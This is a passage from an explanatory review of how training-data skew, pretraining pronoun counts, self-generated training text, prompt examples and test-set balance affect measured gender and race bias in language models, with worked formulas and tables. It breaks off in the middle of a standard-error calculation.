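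The evidence for BERT is weaker than for the simpler models. When the researchers computed the gender score only from words unrelated to the occupation, the correlation was still 0.52 for the bag of words and 0.60 for the word vectors, but −0.04 for BERT. BERT's predictions may have depended on job-related words that women and men use at different rates.

### Class imbalance compared with within-class skew

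Real datasets usually have both problems at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, Subramanian and colleagues varied them separately. Each tweet in their data had a mood label (happy or sad, based on emoji) and a race label (Black or white). A small classifier predicted the mood from the output of DeepMoji, an encoder trained on millions of tweets.

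In one experiment, half the tweets were happy and half were sad, while the racial split within each half varied. At the 80/20 setting, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad tweets were labeled "Black". In the other experiment, the racial split stayed at 80/20 while the share of happy tweets varied. The results below are for training with no correction for bias. The F-score combines precision and the true positive rate (TPR), giving the happy and sad labels equal weight. The gap is the difference in TPR between the two racial groups, averaged over the happy and sad labels.

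| Share of happy tweets | Racial split inside labels | F-score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50/50 | 0.76 | 13 |
| 50% | 60/40 | 0.76 | 21 |
| 50% | 70/30 | 0.74 | 30 |
| 50% | 80/20 | 0.72 | 39 |
| 70% | 80/20 | 0.83 | 38 |
| 80% | 80/20 | 0.80 | 36 |
| 90% | 80/20 | 0.74 | 30 |

Changing the racial split within each label from even to 80/20 tripled the gap but lowered the F-score by only 0.04. The test set for these four rows had an even racial split in each label, so the change came from the training data.

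Class imbalance seems to matter more for performance. As the share of happy tweets rose from 70% to 90%, the F-score fell by 0.09 and the gap became smaller. This result is tentative because each of the last three rows has its own test set, with the same imbalances as the training data, and Subramanian and colleagues warn against comparing these rows.

Bayes' rule offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Class imbalance changes the starting odds of the labels by the same amount for both groups, pushing both towards the common label. This can widen or narrow the gap in error rates, depending on how close each group is to the decision threshold. In the extreme case, a model that labels every tweet happy has no gap, because it misses every sad tweet in both groups.

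Correcting the class imbalance alone may not help the smaller group. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that discarding examples from the larger class can harm a small group within it, because that group loses examples too. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared bias-reduction methods under different levels of class imbalance and skew, and found that these conditions strongly affected which methods did better.

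Skew in the labelled tweets cannot explain the whole gap, which was already 13 points when the racial split was even. Either the encoder carried over differences from its own training, or one group's tweets were harder to classify.

### Newer experiments and other attributes

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the skew in data used to fine-tune BERT to detect toxic comments. The data came from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The attribute here is whether a comment mentions an identity such as race, gender or religion, and these mentions are more common in toxic comments than in others. Mentioning a religion therefore makes a harmless comment look more toxic, by the same arithmetic as for "she".

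The experiments kept the two labels equal in size and the total amount of data constant. Within each label, the smaller group ranged from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger one. Worst-group accuracy was the lowest of four accuracies, measured separately for toxic and non-toxic comments with and without an identity term. It depended strongly on the group ratio and was much higher when the groups were closer in size. The same was true when only the classification layer was retrained on separate data.

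Group imbalance can also lead to unequal error rates when it gives the model no information about the label. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) examined language models that predict a placement level from case notes. The data at times included more than four men for every woman. Most of the models had a lower true positive rate for women, and the difference was especially large in the fine-tuned model. The paper suggests that this model learned to predict men's outcomes better because it had more male examples.

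Unlike the gender cue, this mechanism requires notes about women to express the same outcome differently from notes about men, so that examples of men are less useful for learning about women. The explanation is plausible, but comparing a fine-tuned model with untuned ones cannot confirm it, because fine-tuning changes much more than the number of male examples.

In a more extreme experiment, *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, one on 200 image captions about women and the other on 200 about men. Human annotators had supplied the emotion labels. The paper then ran both copies on one set of 1,000 captions with gender removed.

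The two copies' predictions differed significantly for at least 14 of the 26 emotions. The copy trained on captions about women predicted suffering 79 times, compared with 20 for the other copy, while the copy trained on captions about men predicted fear 59 times, compared with 23. Gender may not be the only cause. Herbert and colleagues note that 200 random captions may cover the emotions unevenly, and that two samples about the same gender might also produce different models.

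Generative models can also be biased in which gender or race they give the people they describe. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, studied this for 39 occupations in Britain and the United States. They fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on responses in which they had set the share of each gender or race, then prompted each model 100 times per occupation. After training on equal numbers of women and men, the models' outputs were on average 5 to 9 percentage points from equality, compared with 25 to 36 points before. Training on equal shares of five racial categories also brought all four models' outputs closer to equality, though less consistently.

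Some of the bias in these models exists before fine-tuning. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on Bias in Bios without training it on the task. The model recognised pastors more often when they had masculine first names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones.

### Does the skew simply mirror the workforce?

The objection that a model is only being accurate when it uses a gender split that exists in the real workforce is partly right. If developers use the model on people with the same gender split as the training data, the probabilities of 93% and 14% are correct on average, and ignoring gender would cause more errors in total, as in the worked example.

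Using gender may improve accuracy only slightly, however. In Bias in Bios, deleting explicit gender words hardly affected accuracy. The training data may also be unrepresentative or out of date. If women's share of surgeons rose from 10% to 30% while their share of nurses stayed the same, the correct factor for a woman would rise from 1/9 to 1/3, but a model trained on the old data would still use 1/9.

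De-Arteaga and colleagues' compounding argument raises a more serious problem: even if the data mirror the workforce, the people whom the model selects will not. Let π be the minority gender's share of an occupation. Its share among the people whom the model correctly identifies is

share after selection = π × TPR(minority) / [π × TPR(minority) + (1 − π) × TPR(majority)]

When a classifier has a lower true positive rate for the minority gender in an occupation, that gender's share of the people correctly identified is lower than its share of the occupation. In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women, and the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. Women would make up 11.6% of the 686 surgeons found, so a recruiter who relied on this classifier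 would see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

Repeated use of the classifier makes the imbalance worse. If each round considered only the surgeons identified in the previous one, and the TPRs for women and men stayed the same, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, then 9.2%, then 7.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds for the recurrent network, letting the TPR gap change with the gender split, and the imbalances also grew. The simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size, because real professions also gain members who never pass through the classifier.

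A similar loop can arise when models train on text that other models wrote. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version, each new biography began with 30 tokens from a human-written one, and in another, they gave the model three human-written examples.

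To test for bias, Proskurina and colleagues asked the model to choose between a person's true occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They combined the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) into one score, which rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies. The score reached 19.4 after five rounds in the version with human-written openings. The model increasingly favoured women among nurses and men among professors, matching the existing skew.

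The results for the version with three examples were less clear. Its score peaked at 18.8 in the second round, then fell back to 13.5, while accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. The loop can therefore amplify bias, but not necessarily in every round.

Training on real workforce proportions does not guarantee realistic outputs. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on these proportions, the gender shares in the outputs were still wrong by an average of 12 to 25 percentage points. For the larger Qwen model and the United States figures, the error rose from 13 points before fine-tuning to 25 afterwards. These averages do not show whether the models exaggerated or understated the real skew.

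The objection is also moral. De-Arteaga and colleagues refer to the idea of *compounding injustice*, which holds that people have a duty not to harm others by drawing on past injustices against them and making those injustices worse. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, a classifier that uses their scarcity as evidence that a woman is not a surgeon adds to that harm. This argument would not apply to an occupation whose gender split had an innocent cause. Even if surgery's split had such a cause, the female surgeons whom the classifier misses would still lose opportunities because its prediction depends partly on how many other women do the same job.

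## Skew in pretraining text and in prompt examples

A model can link gender with occupation before anyone fine-tunes it. One likely cause is pretraining text in which some jobs appear mostly with "he" and others mostly with "she". Counting these pronouns can show that a model's outputs resemble its pretraining text, but not that the pronouns caused the resemblance, because text about nurses differs from text about surgeons in many other ways. Experiments that change only the pronouns and then repeat part of the training give better evidence.

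### Changing the pronouns in pretraining text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of generative models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same English text in the same order. They saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so researchers can return to an earlier point and repeat the rest of the training with altered text.

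The researchers took models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters back to the point where 7% of the training remained (21 billion tokens), replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and finished the training again. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did the same with the last 21% (63 billion tokens).

To measure bias, they adapted WinoBias into a choice between two pronouns. For example, the model receives a sentence about a mover who greets a librarian and chooses "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chooses the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. They also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other, and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

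The altered text lowered the WinoBias score at every size. The largest of the four models went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. The CrowS-Pairs score also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, though it fluctuated during training. The models' general language ability barely declined. Each retrained model was trained on the same text in the same order as the original model, apart from the pronouns, so the altered pronouns must have caused these changes.

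The reversal is informative because a model could score 0.5 without losing any stereotype. If half of the stereotypical answers are "her", a model that always chose "her" would score 0.5. A general preference for "her" could therefore explain a fall towards 0.5, but not below it. To score below 0.5 on such a test, a model has to choose "her" more often for stereotypically male jobs than for stereotypically female ones.

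The reversal also shows that totals over a whole dataset can mislead. Suppose 80% of the pronouns near an occupation word are masculine throughout the original text. After the swap in the last 7%, the masculine share over all of training is still 0.93 × 80%, or about 74%. A model that gave equal weight to all its training text should still follow the stereotype, so the last 7% must have had more influence than its share of the total.

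It is less clear which kind of imbalance mattered, because the experiment changed two kinds at once. In the altered text, every occupation appears only with feminine pronouns. This makes the imbalance between groups as large as possible, but it also removes the differences between occupations, so a pronoun no longer gives any information about the job.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models show less stereotyping on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, however, the larger models were more biased before the swap, and the suggested reason is that they learn correlations in the text more strongly. The experiment did not test either explanation.

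### Changing only the documents that mention an occupation

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) made a narrower change. It used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of generative models whose makers publish the training text and checkpoints. The model had to identify which of two people in a WinoBias sentence the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that followed the stereotype and sentences that went against it.

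They selected the sentence pairs for which the model, at a given checkpoint, answered the stereotypical version correctly and the other version incorrectly. They then searched the text the model had trained on just before that checkpoint for documents mentioning the occupations in those pairs. In one experiment, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in documents about stereotypically male jobs. In another, they changed feminine pronouns to masculine ones in documents about stereotypically female jobs. They left all other documents unchanged, then returned to the previous checkpoint and retrained the model on the edited text.

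| Model | Training steps repeated | Stereotype targeted | Sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5,500 to 6,000 | Male jobs | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 5,500 to 6,000 | Female jobs | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | Male jobs | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | Female jobs | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four experiments, although the researchers changed less than 1% of the tokens. The smaller model was more biased at the start and improved more. Since the swap worked in both directions, a general preference for feminine pronouns cannot explain the results.

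The way Nadkarni and colleagues chose the sentences could have exaggerated the improvement. They selected pairs on which the original model's gap in accuracy was 100 percentage points, and some of its answers will have been right or wrong by chance. Repeating the training would change a few of those answers and narrow the gap, even with unaltered text. They also found that repeating the same training gave slightly different models, because of small variations in how the computers divide the work. They therefore trained three times on the altered text and also repeated the training on the original text for comparison. The larger model's results still rest on only 18 sentence pairs, so one changed answer moves the gap by 5.6 points.

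The swap did not remove all the bias, and Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that these pronouns were not its only cause. The model had already been trained on thousands of batches of unaltered text. It may also learn about gender from documents that contain an occupation word but no pronoun, such as those with a first name.

A parallel experiment on facts supports this possibility. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models still answered many of the questions correctly, with accuracy 31 to 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer. The models stopped learning the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either part. Counting how often words occur together therefore misses some of the text that a model learns from.

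Both OLMo 2 experiments ran early in pretraining, for only 150 or 500 steps. They show that pronouns near occupation words affect bias at that stage, but not how much of the effect would last to the end of pretraining. The experiments on the two model sizes also differed in number of steps and stage of training, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of model size.

### Comparing counts with outputs

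Other researchers have compared the counts in a finished model's training text with what the model writes. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and its training text, Dolma. They took 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

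They also measured how far each occupation was from an even gender split. Construction jobs were 37 percentage points away on average, but healthcare support jobs were only 1 point away and cleaning jobs 2 points. Women are scarce in this text overall, and this group imbalance can make jobs stereotypically associated with women look balanced. A healthcare support worker in the text is much more likely to be female than the average worker, but the distance from 50% doesn't show this.

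The researchers then gave the model prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and collected 50 responses for every combination of occupation, prompt and sampling setting. The gender shares in the responses correlated strongly with those in the training text, but women were slightly rarer in the responses. Thaler and colleagues describe this as amplification. They calculate it as

average change = (1/220) × Σ (share of women in responses − share of women in text)

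This formula measures a general shift towards men or women, not a stronger stereotype. Suppose women make up 70% of the nurses and 30% of the surgeons in a text. If women make up 60% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons in a model's output, the average change is −10 points, although the gap between the two jobs is still 40 points. If another model's output has 90% female nurses and 10% female surgeons, the average change is zero, even though the model exaggerates the stereotype. The correlation with the text is perfect in both cases.

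The counting rules also differ. The researchers counted words within sentences in the training text, but counted whole responses and discarded those that mentioned both genders. These rules could partly explain a slight difference between the two shares.

A newer model in the same family has the opposite bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to write about a person's life, given an occupation and whether the person had attended university. When the prompt did not specify a gender, the model before fine-tuning wrote about women more often than their share of the United States workforce would suggest, for nearly all of 84 occupations. The text, the model and the prompts all differ from those in the earlier study, so it is hard to say which caused the change. The two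 studies share a ranking of occupations, in which care work is more female than construction.

Gadhia and colleagues then followed 15 of these occupations through the stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks that a program can mark. The researchers used another language model to identify the gender of the person in each story. It was right 90.5% of the time in a check on stories with a known gender.

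The odds that the model chose a woman rose after each stage. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice those of the original model. The last column gives the equivalent percentages for an occupation in which the original model chose a woman half the time.

| After training on | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
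| Better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Automatically marked tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Word counts do not predict this change. The example answers and their prompts contain 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, so 51.9% of these words are female. If the model had copied that proportion, the odds would have changed very little. Most mentions of the occupations in the same data refer to men, so a model that followed those mentions would have become more likely to choose men.

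The stereotypes also persisted despite the shift towards women. The odds that a character was female were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. The overall share of women can therefore change while the differences between jobs largely remain.

Part of the first and largest increase may come from the different prompts. The original model cannot follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the beginning of a story to continue, while they gave the later versions a request. The confidence intervals for the three stages also overlap, so the evidence that the odds rose after the first stage is weaker than the evidence that they rose overall. The word counts cover only the example answers, so they do not rule out an influence from the data used in the later stages.

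When the prompt specified a gender, the original model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After training on example answers, its stories about men were more varied than those about women, by about 0.5 standard deviations. Counting male and female words would not lead us to expect this reversal either.

The training method also affects bias. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) introduces Ettin, a set of paired models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair consists of an encoder similar to BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word, and a generative model, which uses only the text before it. The two models in a pair have the same dimensions and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, but their pronoun choices differed in a test of gender bias. Because the pronoun counts in their training text were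 identical, the difference must come from the context each model uses and what it learns to predict. The text still matters, because both models learned their associations from it, but a result about BERT may not apply to a generative model trained on the same data.

### Training on a model's own biographies

Developers collect pretraining data from the web, which now includes text written by language models. To test how this might affect bias, Proskurina and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies it had generated. The classes in their data were balanced, but the gender skew within occupations remained.

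The researchers measured equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates (TPRs), by combining the TPR gaps for the 28 occupations into one score:

score = √[ (1/28) × Σ (TPR gap)² ]

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so a few occupations can determine the result. The table shows this score in percentage points. "Openings" marks the versions with human-written openings, and "examples" marks those with three human-written examples. In the "continued" versions, the researchers kept training the same model from one round to the next. In the "restarted" versions, they went back to an earlier copy of the model before each round and trained it on the newest biographies.

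| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Openings, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Examples, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

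In the control (first row), further training on human-written biographies did not increase the score, so the increases in the other rows come from the generated text and not from more training. In the restarted versions, a single round of training on generated text was enough to raise the score.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of deterioration appear. The early rounds support this. When the bias score peaked in the "examples, continued" version, accuracy in choosing the occupation had fallen by only about 1 percentage point. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, had improved. That improvement is not very reassuring, because a model can predict its own writing more easily than human writing.

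In the later rounds of the same version, the bias score fell back as the model got worse at the task, so these rounds do not support a claim that bias keeps growing. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about the same as guessing. A model that guesses treats women and men alike, so a falling bias score can be a sign of damage rather than fairness.

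The gap also did not fall for every occupation. It shrank for attorneys, from 43.8 points in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth, but it hardly changed for nurses (30.3 to 28.7) and grew for teachers (7.6 to 25.4).

Other tests of bias gave mixed results. In the "openings, continued" version, the model's score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities of stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, the rate at which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. Overall, the results suggest that training on generated biographies raised this small model's TPR gaps in most rounds, by an amount that varied with the method and the round.

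### Why some occupations changed more than others

Training on generated text does not seem to simply strengthen the existing skew, because the most skewed occupations often do not have the largest gaps. After five rounds of the "openings, continued" version, the TPR gap was 4.4 points for dietitians, about 93% of whom are women in the test data, and 49 points for attorneys, about 38% of whom are women.

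The design of the test explains much of this. Each true occupation had one fixed alternative, so gender is a useful clue only if the two occupations have different shares of women. In the table, a positive gap favours women and a negative one favours men.

| True occupation | Women | Alternative | Women | Gap at start | Gap after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 38% | Paralegal | 85% | −20.5 | −49.0 |
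| Nurse | 91% | Physician | 49% | +8.8 | +42.8 |
| Professor | 45% | Teacher | 60% | −21.7 | −31.2 |
| Dietitian | 93% | Nurse | 91% | −0.9 | +4.4 |
| DJ | 14% | Rapper | 10% | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Surgeon | 15% | Dentist | 35% | −4.4 | +0.2 |
| Filmmaker | 33% | Photographer | 36% | +2.6 | +28.7 |

For attorneys and paralegals, the word "she" multiplies the odds of "attorney" over "paralegal" by 0.38/0.85, or about 0.45, while "he" multiplies them by 0.62/0.15, or about 4. Biographies in the two occupations can also be similar, so a model that uses the pronoun as a clue will mistake many female attorneys for paralegals. For dietitians and nurses, the factors are close to 1 and the gap is small. The gap might have been much larger if the alternative to "dietitian" had been "physician".

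The original gender split does not explain every case. Filmmakers and photographers have almost the same share of women, yet the model came to recognise female filmmakers much more often than male ones. Surgeons have a smaller share of women than dentists, but the gap between female and male surgeons disappeared. The model must also have learned something else from the generated biographies, perhaps because it wrote about women and men in the same occupation differently.

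### Skewed examples in the prompt

Developers can also influence a generative model without changing its weights, by putting solved examples in the prompt. If they draw the examples at random from a skewed dataset, the prompt will usually be skewed too. In Proskurina and colleagues' data, about 91% of the nurses are women, so if a prompt contains three nurse biographies chosen at random, there is about a 75% chance (0.91³) that all three are about women.

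*DecodingTrust* (2023), an early evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested how skewed prompt examples affect predictions about people. The prompt contained 32 examples, and the researchers varied how unequal the outcomes in those examples were between women and men. They measured the effect with the demographic parity difference, the gap between the sexes in how often the model predicts the positive outcome.

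As the prompt examples became more unequal, the gap between the sexes in how often the model predicted the positive outcome rose from 3.3 to 12 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and from 10 to 28 for GPT-4. The gap grew more for GPT-4, the more capable model, possibly because it was better at picking up patterns from examples, including the link between sex and outcome.

This measure corresponds to the independence criterion, so it does not show whether the model made more mistakes about women or men. The increase is still evidence that the examples have an effect, as long as the people in the test stay the same while the examples change. Both models are several generations old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

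## How the balance of the test set changes the bias that is measured

A bias score depends on the test set as well as the model. If researchers test the same model on two sets of biographies with different shares of women and men, some measures barely change, while others switch from showing a bias in favour of women to showing one in favour of men.

### One classifier, three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov found this with RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT. They fine-tuned it on Bias in Bios without correcting any imbalance, then tested it on the original test set and on two balanced versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. One version used subsampling, which drops examples of the more common gender, and the other used oversampling, which repeats examples of the rarer one.

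In the table, "correlation" is between each occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data, and "sum" is the total size of the gaps. FPR is the false positive rate. The last three rows show how far the classifier departs from each general criterion, where 0 is ideal.

| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
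| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR gap follows the gender split of the occupations on all three test sets, as it did in De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiments. The precision gap reverses when the test set is balanced. For example, the label "nurse" is more reliable when the classifier gives it to a woman on the original set, but more reliable when it gives it to a man on the balanced sets. The sufficiency score falls by more than half when the set is balanced by oversampling, but rises almost fivefold when it is balanced by subsampling.

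### Why the precision gap reverses

A small example reproduces the reversal. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 3% of the other women and 1% of the other men as nurses. The natural test set has 200 nurses among 1,000 women and 20 nurses among 1,000 men. Subsampling leaves 20 nurses and 800 non-nurses of each gender, while oversampling produces 200 nurses and 980 non-nurses of each gender.

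| | Natural | Subsampled | Oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for women | 180/204 = 88% | 18/42 = 43% | 180/209.4 = 86% |
| Precision for men | 16/25.8 = 62% | 16/24 = 67% | 160/169.8 = 94% |
| Precision gap (points) | +26 | −24 | −8 |
| TPR gap (points) | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Gap in share labelled "nurse" (points) | +18 | +2 | +3 |

The classifier labels women as nurses too often. This lowers precision only a little in the natural set, because so many of the women are nurses. In the balanced set, a smaller share of the women are nurses, so the false positives lower precision more. Orgad and Belinkov give the same explanation for their result.

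Writing precision as odds makes the condition for a reversal exact:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × (nurses / non-nurses)

The ratio TPR/FPR is 0.9/0.03 = 30 for women and 0.8/0.01 = 80 for men. If nurses are equally common among women and men, precision is higher for men. Precision is higher for women only when the ratio of nurses to non-nurses is more than about 2.7 (80/30) times as high among women as among men. In the natural set, that ratio is about 12 times as high among women.

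The formula also explains why the two balanced sets give gaps of different sizes. Subsampling removes most of the nurses, so false positives make up a larger part of the people labelled "nurse". This may be one reason Orgad and Belinkov's sum of precision gaps was larger with subsampling than with oversampling.

The last row of the example corresponds to independence. When women and men have the same mix of occupations, a reasonably accurate classifier will give them similar labels, so the score for independence drops close to zero whether or not the classifier relies on gender.

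The fall in the separation score is harder to explain, because separation compares people with the same true label. Part of the cause is that Orgad and Belinkov compare each gender's outputs with the outputs for both genders combined. If 91% of nurses are women, the combined outputs are close to the women's and far from the men's, whereas in a balanced set they lie halfway between. For small differences, however, this effect can at most halve the score, but the score fell about tenfold. Kullback–Leibler divergences are also very sensitive to outputs that are rare or absent in one group, which may explain some of the rest of the fall, as well as the high sufficiency score after subsampling.

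A precision gap can appear even when error rates are identical. Suppose the classifier had a TPR of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% for both genders, which would satisfy equalized odds. Its precision on the natural test set would be 92% for women and 48% for men, a gap of 44 points, but the gap would be zero on either balanced set. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) shows more generally that when a label is more common in one group, a fallible predictor with equal error rates must differ between groups on other measures, such as precision. In the experiments on tabular data in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), precision gaps grew with the difference in how common the label was, regardless of the training method.

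### Which measures react most to class and group ratios

Brzezinski and colleagues studied the measures without using any particular model. A test with two labels and two groups produces eight counts: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives for each group. The researchers listed all 553,270,671 possible combinations of these counts for 56 people and computed six fairness measures for each. They examined how the distribution of values changed with the share of positive labels (the class ratio) and the share of people in the protected group (the group ratio).

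The six measures fall into pairs that behave alike. Accuracy equality is the gap in the share of correct predictions, and statistical parity is the gap in how often the model gives the positive label.

| Measures | When the class ratio changes | When the group ratio changes | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Mild changes, still many possible values | Distribution changes but stays centred on zero | One group is missing |
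| TPR gap, FPR gap | Very few possible values if the relevant label is rare | Almost no change, apart from more undefined values | One group has nobody with the relevant true label |
| Gaps in precision for the positive and the negative label | Few possible values and many perfect scores at the extremes | Distribution becomes lopsided | The model gives nobody in one group that label |

The class ratio generally mattered more than the group ratio. An extreme case shows why. If a test set contains only two nurses, one woman and one man, the TPR gap can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a model that decided by coin toss would get a perfect score of 0 half the time.

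The researchers then trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, a dataset of United States census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied one ratio from 0.01 to 0.99 while keeping the other at 0.5, and repeated each test 50 times. Accuracy equality and statistical parity were the most stable as the class ratio changed. The TPR gap became unstable when high earners were rare, and the FPR gap became unstable when they were very common. The precision gaps were even less stable. At a class ratio of 0.01, a test set of about 363 people contains only three or four high earners.

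This experiment changed the training data along with the test data, so it cannot separate their effects. A weakness of the enumeration is that it treats every set of counts as equally likely, including those of models that are nearly always wrong. Brzezinski and colleagues defend this as the approach with the fewest assumptions, but acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect and undefined scores occur.

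The results still give reason for caution in occupation classification. When researchers compute a TPR gap for one occupation at a time, that occupation is the positive class and the other 27 are the negative class. Nearly every occupation is then a rare label, and the TPR gap is least reliable for rare labels.

### Balanced and natural samples of census records

Statistical parity was stable in those tests, but it can change a great deal when the test set has within-class skew, such as a different share of women among high earners than among low earners. Brzezinski and colleagues kept that share the same in both groups of their Adult samples, so their tests did not include this skew.

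Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared balanced test sets with randomly drawn ones. They converted Adult records into sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each person's income. They tested nine ways of prompting it, eight of which included solved examples intended to reduce bias. They drew three test sets of each kind, each containing 512 people. The balanced sets had equal numbers in each combination of group and income, while the random sets kept the natural proportions.

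Measured bias was lower on the balanced test sets in 77.8% of comparisons. Averaged over the eight methods with examples, moving from the balanced to the natural test sets raised the statistical parity gap by 138.4% and the TPR gap by 49.7%. The averages below cover all nine methods.

| | Balanced | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: statistical parity gap | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| Sex: TPR gap | 0.093 | 0.089 |
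| Race: statistical parity gap | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| Race: TPR gap | 0.090 | 0.172 |

For sex, the statistical parity gap more than doubled while the TPR gap hardly moved. If a model has the same TPR and FPR for both groups, then

statistical parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference between the groups in the share of people whose true label is positive

If a model has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1 for both sexes, and high earners make up 30% of men and 10% of women, the gap in the rate of positive predictions is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If high earners were equally common among men and women in the test set, the gap would be zero. Much of the increase that Li and colleagues found for sex could therefore come from income differences in the data, without any change in how the model treats women and men with the same income. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) also distinguishes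 TPR and FPR, which are calculated among people with the same true label, from the overall rate of positive predictions, which also depends on how common that label is.

The rise in the TPR gap for race needs another explanation, and one candidate is chance.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a test set includes 90 paralegals, 76 women and 14 men. That is roughly what a test set of 20,000 biographies would contain if paralegals were as rare and as skewed as in Leteno and colleagues' data. Assume that the model's true TPR is 0.7 for both genders, so there is no bias to find. The standard error of the measured gap, which is its typical random error, is

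standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 14 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 76) = √(0.0150 + 0.0028) ≈ 0.133

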